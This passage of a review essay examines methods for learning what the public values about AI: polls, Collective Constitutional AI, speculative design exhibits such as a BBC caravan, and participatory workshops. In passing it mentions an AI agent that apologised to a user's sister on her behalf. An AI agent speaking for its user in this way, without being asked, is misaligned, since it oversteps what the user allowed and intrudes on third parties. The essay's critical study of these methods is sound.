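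Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, which let them approve of both. Safety scored higher again, but even the less popular features scored above the midpoint, so choosing safety did not mean rejecting regulation that promotes innovation. Respondents preferred safety in all three fields of use and in all seven countries, although the preference was not statistically significant in China. Opinion on who should regulate varied much more by country and subject. Brazilians slightly preferred that companies regulate themselves, Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference between the two.

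The preference for safety has persisted through more changes to the question than any other result on AI described here. But the proposals named safety and innovation only as aims, so the experiment cannot show how much innovation people would give up for a given gain in safety.

### Answers in people's own words

Pollsters can also ask questions without answer options. Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, the US polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 US adults open questions about AI and recorded their spoken answers. It then transcribed the answers and sorted them into categories.

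The firm first asked only how people felt about AI. The largest group, 33%, were concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, lost jobs and misinformation. A few people said, unprompted, that even those who build AI don't seem to feel in control of it. Spoken answers also revealed gaps in people's knowledge that a rating scale would have hidden. Most people had little to say about particular AI companies because they couldn't tell them apart. When asked, 13% said they hadn't heard that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had published sexualised images of women and children.

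Slingshot Strategies claims that people raise issues in this format "without being led", which is true of the opening question but not of most later ones. Before asking about jobs, the firm told respondents that an AI executive had said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. 48% then expressed fear of AI replacing workers or strong opposition to it. Somebody also has to sort the answers into categories after the interview, so the pollster still supplies a set of options.

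The questions about war show how much an introduction can affect answers. Slingshot Strategies told people that Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had refused to let the US military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It then asked what they thought of AI in war, and most of those who answered opposed it. When the firm next told them that the military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, a plurality supported this. Slingshot Strategies attributes the change to the second question being specific and the first abstract. But the introduction to the "abstract" question had mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the two questions described different uses of AI. Respondents also distinguished between AI that analyses information and AI that makes decisions. If this distinction explains the change, they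 applied the same value, human control, to two different cases.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Participants can also write the statements that other participants vote on. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used this method in 2023 to let the public write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful". The model produces pairs of responses, and the principles determine which one the training favours.

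To make a public version of a chatbot's principles, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*) recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out anyone who had never come across generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online consultation tool, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own principles. After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements, which later participants voted on.

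Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no way to do so. Many AI agents can now send messages, so that reason would be much weaker today.

Software then divided the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 95% of the larger group but only 30% of the smaller one agree, the score is about 0.29, even though about 72% of all participants agree. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95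 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score among these statements was 0.723. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model.

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version emphasized objectivity and impartiality more, and it more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Participants also asked for responses adapted to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's version did not specifically cover.

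Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two performed about equally well on tests of language (72.3% correct for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

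These differences are consistent with the public constitution but don't show that the model follows it. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

There are also doubts about whom the constitution represents. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring limits this by requiring each statement to have support from both groups, but it doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group. It also drops contested statements, so the constitution records what people agree on, which may not be what they care about most. Participants voted without discussion, and the researchers didn't ask them what a chatbot should do when two principles conflict, leaving that to the model.

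### Later exercises by developers

The Collective Intelligence Project has since run Global Dialogues, a series of international public consultations. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced a round on how far people trust AI agents and how they would trade convenience, privacy and speed against oversight. It predicts that the line between an agent "acting for you" and "acting as you" will blur. That blurring is close to what angered the woman whose agent apologised to her sister.

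Trust in AI companies was high in Asia, at 31.9%, and trust in governments was lower, while the reverse was true in Europe. How much oversight people wanted often correlated with whether their society trusted institutions or technology more. The announcement doesn't include the number of participants. The organisation developed the round with the Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum, in which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab works with Meta, Microsoft and other companies.

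Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried letting AI agents speak for members of the public. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested three ways for people to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, with 746 participants. In one, the participant discussed the budget with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then joined the discussion on their behalf. In the third, a single model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

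Most participants preferred to speak for themselves, and they changed their views more when they did. Having an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

In 5,947 further discussions among agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent had more influence on the budget if its instructions told it to write long messages or be less cooperative. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on four other companies' models. Two people with the same values could therefore have unequal influence because one wrote a better prompt or used a different model.

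The researchers first asked such agents to write a policy in words. In 1,000 simulated discussions, the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Lasting disagreement appeared only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget. Simulated people are weak evidence about real ones, but some of the consensus in Collective Constitutional AI may have the same cause. People can easily agree that a chatbot should be helpful, honest and impartial when they don't have to choose between these principles.

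## Speculative objects shown to the public

People easily agree on general principles for AI, partly because the principles leave out the situations in which people would have to apply them. Speculative designers supply a situation by building something that might exist in a few years, letting people see or use it, and asking what they think of it. For example, someone who ticked "human oversight" in a questionnaire may find out what she wants to oversee when she sits in front of a television that also monitors her.

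### From critical design to experiential futures

Blythe and Encinas trace the practice from the radical Italian designers of the 1960s through British art schools. At one of them, the Royal College of Art in London, Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby rejected the view that designers exist to serve industry. They made objects and images that were not designs for manufacturable products, to get people arguing about where science and technology might lead. This work became known as critical design. In *Speculative Everything* (2013), Dunne and Raby gave design a broader purpose they called "social dreaming".

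Design fiction places an invented product inside a story so that people treat it as real for a while. Researchers usually credit the concept to the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling. According to *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023), he defined it as a combination of science fiction and industrial design, and hoped it would help both overcome a failure to imagine effectively. In the film *Minority Report* (2002), characters control computers by waving their hands and treat this as routine. David Kirby, who has written about technology in cinema, calls such a device a diegetic prototype. It works in the world of the story, so the audience can judge it in use even though nobody has built it. In *Design Fiction*, Bleecker (2009) compared designed objects to props or conversation pieces.

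Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Talk Futures*, distinguish critical design, which aims at controversy, from speculative design, which explores "what if" questions, and from design fiction, which relies most on storytelling. In practice, a single object can easily fit all three labels.

Stuart Candy and Jake Dunagan stage scenes from possible futures that people can walk into, an approach they call experiential futures. For a 2006 project on Hawaii in 2050, commissioned by the state legislature, they staged four scenes for 600 people, including a debate between candidates for governor and a citizenship ceremony for climate refugees. *Speculative Design and the Future of an Ageing Population* (Voss, Revell and Pickard, 2015) reports that 92% agreed afterwards that the experience "was thought-provoking and motivates me to action". That statement combines two claims about the event,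 so the answers don't show what participants wanted for Hawaii.

### How designers get from a trend to a value

In a typical project, the designer picks a trend, invents an ordinary object or setting that presupposes it, presents it to the public, records the reactions and infers values from them. Each step involves the designer's own judgement. Voss and colleagues are unusually open about this in describing three workshops they ran for the UK Government Office for Science, which was studying the effects of an ageing population. As far as they knew, nobody had actively used speculative design in UK policymaking before. Although the workshops were about old age, they filled their pictures with things like self-driving cars and a robot repair shop.

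They began by searching the research literature for trends in work, services and transport. A designer who chooses a trend assumes it will continue, often without explaining how. Sanchez and colleagues criticise research on people and computers for "leaps into the future" that skip the steps in between. If the designer leaves those steps out, visitors may spend the session rejecting an unlikely future.

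Voss and colleagues then made six digital images of life in 2040, set in Swansea, Leicester and Manchester, where the workshops took place. They kept most of each scene familiar, and one participant remarked that the robot repair shop looked like the household appliance shops in Swansea. They left people out to avoid stereotypes, but every group complained that the scenes looked empty and unfriendly, and perhaps even under some sinister control. Participants also asked what the lack of rain in Manchester implied about climate change, but the designers had left it out because it was hard to draw. A facilitator who recorded these reactions as fear of authoritarian rule and worry about the climate would have mistaken side effects of the artwork for public concerns.

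How the images are presented also matters. In Leicester, participants discussed a single image in depth but said they would have liked another to compare it with. In Swansea, participants saw three and were tired by the last. For Manchester, the designers made two versions of the same transport system, one publicly and one privately governed. This was the best of the three designs for learning about values, because participants could react to the difference between the pictures and not only to the general mood of each.

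The facilitators guided the discussion with coloured question cards. The green card asked what people liked about an image and the red card what they disliked. Other cards covered gut feelings, changes people would make to their own lives and changes they wanted from governments or companies. Voss and colleagues found the green card useful because people shown an unfamiliar world tend to look for faults. The facilitators also steered participants away from complaints about present-day parking charges and towards the question of who would have access to self-driving cars. This kept the discussion on 2040, but a complaint about parking charges may show what a person cares about.

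Reactions still need interpreting, because an object can provoke a strong reaction without showing the reason for it. One image showed high-rise blocks of fully serviced flats. A younger participant thought they looked like a prison, while a retired one thought they would be a good place to downsize to. The retired participant may have valued convenience, company or lower bills, and the facilitator could find out which only by asking. The same problem arises with the woman whose agent apologised to her sister.

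### A living room in a caravan

Researchers at the universities of Nottingham and Lancaster, working with the BBC's research department, turned a teardrop caravan into a living room of the near future. Up to three people sit on a sofa and watch a short drama that AI has supposedly adapted to them. A voice modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, guides them through the experience. The windows turn opaque, the lights change colour with each scene, and a fan blows on them when the heroine is out in the wind. A small printer produces a receipt listing the data the system has collected about the audience.

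*Experiencing mundane AI futures* (Pilling, Coulton and colleagues, 2022) describes the caravan's first showing, at the World Museum in Liverpool over two days in August 2021. The voice introduced each sensor and asked for consent to collect data. The designers often allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer, to draw attention to how little choice real consent requests give people. All 75 visitors agreed. Pilling and colleagues suggest that the setting or the beguiling effect of a voice may explain this. Visitors had come to see an exhibit, and refusing would have spoiled it, so their consent is poor evidence of what they would accept at home.

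The team had planned from the outset to draw on the breaching experiment, a method from sociology. Harold Garfinkel devised it to reveal expectations that people rely on but seldom notice. In his first experiment, students asked acquaintances to explain clear remarks. One woman said she had had a flat tyre, and when the student asked what she meant, she called it a crazy question. She expected listeners to fill in the obvious, but she would probably never have listed that expectation if asked what she wanted from a conversation.

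*Experiencing the Future Mundane* (Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to watching television. To show what companies usually keep out of sight, signs announced that AI was in the room, and captions on the screen showed when the system was collecting data. A robotic arm came out of a cupboard and pointed a camera at people's faces. In a typical session, a voice said the visitors' "generally agreeable features" meant that they consented to further profiling. It then claimed to have checked a face against a health service database and found a medium to high risk of heart disease. One visitor said she didn't want to sign the receipt "for that heart disease thing", but she signed it.

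The AI was fake, and operators outside the caravan watched and listened to visitors and triggered the effects themselves. They didn't tell visitors this, even afterwards, so some people may have left believing that a machine had assessed their hearts. Crabtree and colleagues write that everyone experienced the caravan as real, but they also report that some visitors found it staged or thought people were talking through the machines. Those visitors' comments may have been about the performance as much as the television.

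At two showings in 2023, the researchers interviewed 30 people at MediaCity in Salford, a centre of television production, and 20 at the Bath Digital Festival. Each interview lasted about 15 minutes. Most visitors took constant data collection for granted, and one called it "part of the covenant we have now". But the vast majority didn't want such a television at home. They found it odd that the voice kept telling them they were in control while it made the decisions.

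One visitor objected that they wanted to watch a programme and then discuss it with somebody who had seen the same one. Another said people wouldn't want the pornography they watch to affect their recommendations on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service. A third expected new equipment to break and be expensive to replace. Visitors were more willing to accept AI as a concierge that helped them choose. They wanted data sharing to be off by default, and they wanted a kill switch, a list of everyone receiving their data and a way to make the system forget them.

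When an interviewer asked one visitor in Salford about having the system at home, the visitor raised control unprompted, saying "as long as it's under my control all the time". Others mentioned control after the interviewer had asked, "Would you like to control what AI does with your data?" Hardly anyone would say no to that question. The researchers also grouped remarks that seemed to belong together and blended phrases from different people into a single account, so readers can't tell how many visitors wanted a kill switch.

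### Officials and students

*Contestable Camera Cars* is sometimes relevant to debates about public values, but its participants were officials. Alfrink and colleagues made a film of just under two minutes about a car that uses cameras and AI to find rubbish in the street. In the film, people feel watched and avoid public spaces, the software mistakes useful objects for rubbish, and an outdated model sends collectors to the wrong places. Residents ask for an explanation, contact the city, discuss their complaint with an official and get the system changed.

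Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI, ten of them in urban innovation and research. They picked the first five and asked them to suggest others. From the interviews, they identified 13 obstacles to letting citizens challenge public AI systems, such as a shortage of staff to answer complaints. Some officials also described what citizens think, for example that younger people are more cautious about sharing data. These impressions are second-hand, and the study can't establish what Amsterdam residents value.

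The officials' responses show that an audience can find fault with the assumptions behind a speculative object. The film presents complaints as a way to improve the system. One official said that the procedure in the film depended on "a very assertive citizen" and an official with time to listen. Several others raised what they called reporting inequality, in which people in affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often and so get better service. The city had tried camera cars partly to correct this, and a system that changed whenever somebody complained could bring the inequality back.

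Residents might well have raised different objections to the same film. People who seldom contact the city could have explained why they don't, whereas the officials could only guess. Some officials suggested taking consultations to local festivals and community centres instead of waiting for residents to come forward. Showing the film in those places would test it better than showing it to more people who run AI systems.

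Google DeepMind's *Model Machines* was a public exhibition of work by students on the Material Futures course at Central Saint Martins, an art school in London. With help from the company's researchers, each student had nine weeks to design a future use of AI and build a prototype that people could experience. The prototypes included a menopause companion, a device for translating between trees and humans, and a confessional booth run by AI. Google DeepMind concludes that AI has countless creative uses that the public has not yet imagined.

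The exhibition supports that conclusion for the students' ideas, but the company's account reports no visitors' reactions, so it gives no evidence of what the public values. A confessional booth could have been a good way to find out, since visitors might have said whether they would confess to a machine and whether its forgiveness would mean anything to them. The brief also encouraged a hopeful answer by asking how AI might benefit humanity. The company, which sells AI and so has an interest in public trust, says such visions are integral to building that trust.

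Teachers can also influence students' work by choosing most of the concerns before the students decide what to make, as the organisers of a summer school in Italy did in September 2024. *History-grounded Design Speculation as a Method for AI Impact Anticipation* (Lupetti, Van Der Maden and colleagues, 2025) describes how 14 master's students there made speculative objects about AI and exhibited them. The students first visited a museum devoted to Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century physician who claimed that some people were born criminals. The organisers chose him because critics of AI see parallels with phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the skull. The organisers then gave the students cards with ideals such as "Purity" and "Fitness" as starting points.

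### What a concrete object adds

A speculative object gives everyone the same thing to react to, whereas survey respondents may each have a different AI in mind. Visitors to the caravan all reacted to a television that scanned their faces and chose the ending of a drama. They could still interpret the television differently, as participants did with the serviced flats in Leicester, but the researchers knew what any disagreement was about.

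Visitors to the caravan also expressed two attitudes that a general question about privacy would have combined. Like most respondents in Annenberg's surveys, they expected AI to harm privacy. They had largely resigned themselves to this, but many objected to using the data for entertainment at home. A pollster could ask about this distinction, but only after someone had noticed that people make it.

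Crabtree and colleagues support their case by comparing the caravan with a study that the BBC commissioned from Ipsos. In 15 workshops across the UK, the US and Australia, 150 people discussed written scenarios about generative AI in the media. Like the caravan's visitors, they wanted AI to assist humans, not replace them, and asked for transparency and human oversight. They also worried that AI-written storylines would put human connection at risk. A visitor to the caravan described this loss more concretely, as having nobody to talk to about the same show.

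This is the best example of what the method can add, but it doesn't prove that the workshops missed a value. The Ipsos study covered a much broader subject and different people, and the caravan's own designers judged their results to be richer. To test the claim, a researcher would have to randomly assign people from the same population to either the caravan or a scenario workshop about the same television, then have someone compare what the two groups said without knowing which group was which.

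### Designers' worries and visitors' values

Critics can reasonably ask whether designers are hearing their own concerns repeated back. Before the Liverpool showing, the caravan team had adopted three principles for systems that use personal data. Users should be able to understand what happens to their data (legibility), manage it (agency) and renegotiate the terms or withdraw (negotiability). After the interviews in 2023, Crabtree and colleagues recommended nearly the same principles, namely more transparency, detailed user controls and the ability to revoke access. The exhibit itself probably prompted visitors to talk about data, because they had just watched a robotic arm inspect their faces.

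The designers didn't invent the concerns about transparency and human oversight, though they may have made them more prominent. The Ipsos participants asked for both without seeing a robotic arm, and control over AI is the value best supported by surveys. But this also means that the caravan wasn't needed to discover these concerns. Remarks on subjects the designers had not built in, such as pornography and the cost of broken equipment, are better evidence for the method. Designers could make this easier to judge by listing every concern the object is meant to raise before the public sees it.

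It is less clear whom the visitors represent. The team recruited people near cafés at a media centre and a technology festival, and did not record their ages, occupations or experience with AI. When a reviewer noted how articulate the visitors were about technology, Crabtree and colleagues replied that this was "not due to the selection process" but a result of their method. They have no data that could support this. Television producers and festival visitors would probably have had a lot to say about smart televisions whatever method was used.

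The researchers also argue that it matters less who takes part, because breaching experiments bring out expectations that nearly everyone in a culture shares. Almost anyone would have found Garfinkel's question about the flat tyre absurd. They accept that the caravan would produce different results in places where people watch television communally or outside the home. But the argument applies only to what people take for granted. Visitors disagreed about which companies they trusted with their data, and fifty passers-by can't show how common each view is.

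Many speculative objects reach an even narrower audience. Voss and colleagues note that much of this work stays in galleries, closer to the art world than to the public it is meant to engage. An earlier version of their project, *The Living Room of the Future*, was shown in several galleries, and the team built the next version in a caravan to reach more people. That helped, but the caravan has room for only three people at a time. The researchers carried out their 50 interviews over five days, and a survey can reach a thousand people in that time.

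Failures may also go unreported. Cheon, Sher and colleagues (2019) observe in *I Beg to Differ* that most research on design fiction workshops concentrates on outcomes that appear successful. The caravan team judged its own method effective, and Voss and colleagues wrote that their workshops went "extremely well", though they were frank about what went wrong. If designers mostly publish the objects that started a good conversation, readers will overestimate how often objects do.

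Some designers deny that they are measuring anything. Lupetti and colleagues say that researchers should use these encounters to ask questions and make new connections, rather than to collect feedback and solve a problem. Alfrink and colleagues judged their film by whether people were willing and able to engage with it thoughtfully. Designers can claim to have started a discussion without a representative sample, but they need one to say what the public wants.

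Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum, in *Evaluating Design Fiction* (2020), argue that no single standard can apply to all design fiction, because the term covers many different practices. They describe six traditions that evaluators can borrow from: critical design, literary theory, design-studio group critiques, user studies, scenarios and personas, and thought experiments. An evaluator should choose the one that fits the kind of knowledge a project claims to produce. A literary critic might ask whether the caravan's story is coherent. Someone judging it as a thought experiment might ask whether it isolates a principle. It doesn't, because it combines surveillance, personalised drama and an irritating voice.

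Crabtree and colleagues recorded no demographic details because they were "not conducting an experiment in the classical sense", but they also draw conclusions about what people will accept in their homes, as a user study would. To support those conclusions, they would need to say who took part and how many people held each view. A second caravan would also help, with the same television and drama but without the robotic arm and the running commentary on data. If visitors to both caravans asked for a kill switch, the designers could be more confident that they hadn't prompted the idea.

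## Workshops and writing tasks in which the public imagines the future

Designers can also keep their own concerns out of a speculative object by letting members of the public make it, which researchers call participatory speculative design. They give people modelling clay or an unfinished story, ask them to imagine a future with AI, and study the results. Someone designing her own television, for example, can leave out the face-scanning camera that visitors to the caravan could only react to.

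Advocates of this approach distrust experts as well as designers. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) argue in *My Future with My Chatbot* that experts may not foresee how a technology will affect people whose lives they don't share, and that developers tend to be too optimistic about their own systems. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) add in *Hopeful Failure* that researchers sometimes retell the views of marginalised groups from their own perspective. People who write their own stories have more say over which problems the stories include.

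Researchers still choose the starting point, however. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) gave participants the beginning of a story about a future use of AI, which broke off where a character had to make a decision. Participants then said what the character should choose, or how they would design the robot. *Design Considerations for Data Daemons* (2021) used a shared fiction, the "Data Daemon", to help workshop participants imagine the ethical management of personal data. The researchers thought the fiction gave participants a common language and freed them to be more ambitious. But it also directed them towards managing data, when some might have preferred companies to collect less of it. In participatory design, the designer influences participants through the instructions rather than the object, so the instructions need as much scrutiny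 as a designed object such as the caravan's robotic arm.

### A personal agent made of Lego

AI Otherwise is a study of what people want from a personal AI agent they could trust. It was run by Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS), a research project at the University of Southampton. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops from 2024 and 2025. The first two were for members of the public, with eight people in December 2024 and six in January 2025. They included students, retirees, journalists, priests and legal experts. The researchers write that recruitment is always difficult but don't explain how they found the participants.

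Each workshop began with a short introduction to AI agents, including good and bad examples. Participants then built models of the agents they wanted from Lego, Play-Doh, magazine cuttings and office supplies, and described them to the group. They also completed two stories set in 2035, one in which the narrator wakes up to find that something extraordinary has happened with their AI agent, and one in which something awful has. The second story made even participants who loved their agents imagine them going wrong.

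Schneiders and colleagues count 14 finished objects, while the catalogue in the project's workbook, CCAIS's *AI Otherwise*, lists 15. One participant, who had one grandparent caring full-time for the other, made a robot to do the carer's work. Another made a catlike companion for people who, like the participant, are not very good at communicating. A third imagined a device that would let two disabled friends who live far apart feel that they were skiing together in Switzerland. Another object was an assistant to help congregations check what they are taught against religious texts.

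Participants disagreed about whether an agent should look human. One thought a robot with facial features would give more natural responses, but another insisted that an agent "must not look like anything human". A third wanted people in 2035 to be able to tell humans from humanoids. The workshops brought out this concern, but Annenberg and YouGov published no survey question about it.

The 43 participants in the third workshop were officials, AI experts, people from industry and staff of non-governmental organisations. Their views are weak evidence of what the public values, so only the other 14 of the 57 people in the series provide useful evidence about the general public. In five groups, the participants in the third workshop placed the objects on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and discussed whether each would work and what it would need from government and industry. Schneiders and colleagues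 regret that the people who had made the objects were not there to explain them.

Researchers usually analyse such sessions by transcribing them, labelling passages with codes such as "privacy" or "loneliness", and grouping the codes into themes. According to *AI Otherwise Workshop* (2024), a page by team member Beining Zhang, the project used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers treat their own judgement as part of the analysis and examine how their background affects it. The team hasn't yet published its themes. Schneiders and colleagues instead draw lessons about running workshops, and CCAIS's project page for *AI Otherwise* describes the study as ongoing.

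The quotations in the workbook show how much judgment coding requires. One participant, who imagined a robot that could explore a forest, said that fallen leaves and branches are hard to tell apart because both are brown, and that teaching a robot the difference would take a lot of data. CCAIS also prints the end of this remark on its own: "it requires us to collect a lot of data. That's not what I want." The speaker was probably objecting to the effort of training the robot, but the excerpt alone sounds like a defence of privacy. Someone else did raise privacy, by asking how the company behind an agent would treat and store its users' data. A coder who read the excerpt without its context could count two people who cared about privacy when there was probably only one.

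In the quoted remarks, no participant asks for a way to stop or overrule the agent, although the survey evidence is stronger for human control than for any other value. One participant wanted the agent to be a "relationship manager". The instructions may explain the lack of such requests, since people inventing a helper have little reason to think about restraining it. The awful stories could have prompted such thoughts, but the only one in the workbook is about an agent that glitches and cooks the rubbish instead of taking it out. The task also gave participants little opportunity to say they would rather not have an agent.

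Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge their own influence. They are computer scientists, and they chose the examples that participants saw first. They ask whether they can be objective, answer "No. Of course not", and say that being aware of their biases helps them to nudge people less. This awareness may help, but only a comparison could show how much. For example, the team could have someone sceptical of agents give the introduction to half the groups.

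### Broken machines and brain chips

Basoah and colleagues wanted to know what stories Black Americans would tell if invited to be hopeful about AI. They advertised through personal networks and group chats, and 172 people answered a screening survey. Of these, 71 qualified and ten took part in two 90-minute online workshops. All ten were aged 18 to 34 and had used AI writing tools, a category that includes autocorrect as well as ChatGPT.

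The researchers adapted a surrealist game in which several people draw parts of one figure without seeing the whole. One participant wrote the introduction to a story, a second wrote the climax, and a third wrote the conclusion. The third could not see the introduction. The instructions were to imagine a world in which AI and society coexist in harmony.

In the stories, the technology keeps breaking down. A woman loses the smartwatch that runs her life and gets used to living without it. A student's AI assistant cooks the wrong meals and mixes up the timetable, so the student turns to a paper calendar and to people in the community. Smart glasses can't follow a stranger's tone and accent. In two stories, the authorities force people to have AI in their brains, and the characters rebel.

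Basoah and colleagues call this pattern "hopeful failure", because the characters rediscover abilities they had stopped using. The researchers take it as evidence of a tension between relying on AI and wanting autonomy. But the breakdowns may reflect the conventions of fiction as much as the writers' values. A story with a climax needs something to go wrong, and one participant remarked that few films about technology are entirely positive.

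The discussions after the writing are better evidence, because participants spoke for themselves. One said that her generation could go back to pen and paper if it had to. Another said consent was "really big", especially in healthcare. A third connected the faulty glasses with her own experience of people not understanding her dialect, and a fourth feared that people would stop speaking languages that AI doesn't cover. All of them had talked about dialect and AI in an earlier session of the same research, so the stories didn't introduce the subject. But participants were describing their own experiences, so it is unlikely that the researchers planted the concern.

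Only two stories explained where their AI came from. Basoah and colleagues suggest that participants either had little interest in how AI works or were reflecting how opaque real systems are. A simpler explanation is that three strangers writing a short story together have little room for technical background.

### Dialogues in three countries and a workshop without consensus

In the workshop in *Co-Living with Intelligent Artifacts*, eight young participants in China worked with researchers on scenarios of life with robots and other intelligent objects. The researchers sorted the ethical issues into three groups: dilemmas between emotion and control, "socio-cultural projections", and changes in the relationship between humans and machines. The first is close to a conflict of values, but the other two are broad enough to cover almost anything people say about robots.

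Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025), in *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, held longer sessions, of three and a half or six hours, with 30 lay people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. They chose participants to vary in gender, age and knowledge of AI. In July and August 2024, the participants learned about generative AI and discussed what a desirable future would look like in education, public services or the arts. They assessed risks, listed the people affected and proposed measures. They could also decide against using the technology, which the Southampton task hardly allowed.

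A later comparison, *Participatory Design Futuring Visions Through a Social Practice Theory Lens*, found that better access through technology was central both to these dialogues and to a study of virtual worlds in Japan. It also criticises such projects because they often stress how good the process was and how much participants learned, but leave the practical use of the results vague.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop for specialists. Of the 75 people who registered, 41 worked in academia, 15 in civil society, 11 in industry, seven in government and one at a foundation. The workshop's method is useful here because the organisers deliberately did not seek consensus. They cite research suggesting that groups under pressure to agree suppress minority views.

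Groups of seven to nine people first described the world they wanted in ten years. They agreed on a great deal, including economic justice, human connection, democratic governance, personal agency and sustainability, but this agreement broke down when they had to propose actions. One group wrote in its list that openness "is compulsory" and also that systems should stay closed when this protects marginalised communities. Elsewhere, one proposal would shield developers of open models from legal consequences, while another would hold developers liable for foreseeable harm.

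Participants in Collective Constitutional AI did not go through this second stage. Smith and colleagues could also have published a list of shared values if they had stopped after the first session.

Smith and colleagues describe their design inconsistently. They write that the organisers chose not to pursue consensus, but later that the organisers had initially expected views to converge. They also identified the conflicts mostly by comparing written proposals, rather than from open arguments between participants. Some people who wrote opposing proposals might have found a compromise if someone had pointed out the conflict.

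*Engaging the public in technological futures* describes a Lancaster study of AI and connected devices in public spaces. People who were not necessarily designers or technology experts made prototypes at two workshops. The researchers then held two public exhibitions, followed by a workshop with policymakers. In the Southampton series, by contrast, the objects went straight to specialists, who judged whether they were feasible. A public exhibition can test whether strangers share the makers' concerns, which matters more for learning what the public values than whether an engineer could build the object by 2035.

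### The same word for different values

Autonomy, or human control, is a theme in most of these studies. Young design professionals in Japan and Germany made it central to the futures they imagined for *Exploring the Reflective Space of AI Narratives*, although those in Japan drew on local popular culture. *Futuring Social Assemblages*, a 24-participant study of AI in people's social lives, found that such AI can threaten its user's agency and identity, often worsens the problems between people that it is meant to ease, and can invade the privacy of others who never chose to use it, such as the sister who received an apology written by an agent.

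Researchers in this field share a vocabulary, though, and may give the same label to different concerns. For Smith and colleagues' specialists, agency mostly meant control over their data. In the stories by Black Americans, autonomy meant being able to cope when a device fails, or being free to refuse an implant. The woman whose agent apologised to her sister wanted nobody else to speak for her. A rule that gave people full control over their data would not help the student with the broken assistant. A researcher would have to check what people in each group wanted to control before concluding that human control matters across cultures.

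Human connection also recurs, in the Southampton companions and the skiing friends, the student's reliance on the community, and the specialists' hopes for AI that strengthens social bonds. Some values came up in only one group. Only the Southampton participants, who included priests, imagined a faith assistant, and it was the specialists who raised environmentally friendly supply chains. In the Black American workshops, people described their own experiences of machines and people failing to understand their dialect.

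A value that came up in only one group may still be common elsewhere. The Southampton participants were inventing household helpers and had no particular reason to talk about dialect. To learn whether concern about dialect differs between the two populations, a researcher would have to give both the same task.

### Writing tasks for larger samples

A workshop seldom has room for more than a few dozen people, but a researcher can send a writing task to many more. Kieslich and colleagues put one in an online survey of 106 people in the US. They asked for a short story about the future impact of personal chatbots, good or bad, with a setting, characters and a plot. It had to be at least 1,000 characters long, a little under 200 words. The researchers disabled pasting and asked writers to confirm that they had not used AI. They promised an extra $2 to the writers of the best tenth of the stories.

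Afterwards, each participant explained why the effects in their story mattered to them and how those effects related to their values. Because participants name the values themselves, researchers coding the responses have less to infer than they would from a reaction alone, such as liking the serviced flats in Leicester. Participants may still invent a respectable reason after writing the story, especially if they chose the plot because it was exciting.

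Kieslich and colleagues identified the effects in each story, classed them as effects on individuals or on society, and counted how often each occurred. They report a wide range of effects, some of which may matter only to small groups. They also compared the counts across writers and report differences by background and attitude to AI.

These counts do not estimate how many people hold a value. Each person wrote one story, so someone who cares about both privacy and jobs may have mentioned only one of them. The instructions also described limitations of chatbots, such as inaccuracy, bias and privacy risks, and a writer short of ideas could pick one of these. The researchers asked for creativity and judged which stories earned the bonus, and this may have favoured dramatic plots over likely ones.

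*Particip-AI* (2024) asks participants to imagine uses for two invented technologies, "Tech-X" for the near future and the more capable "Tech-X 10" for the far future. For each use, they list the benefits, the harm if someone misuses it and the harm if it fails or works badly. They also consider the harms and benefits of not developing it, which few surveys ask about. For example, someone who dislikes the idea of an AI doctor has to think about patients who might otherwise see no doctor, so her answer reveals more about her priorities than a forecast would.

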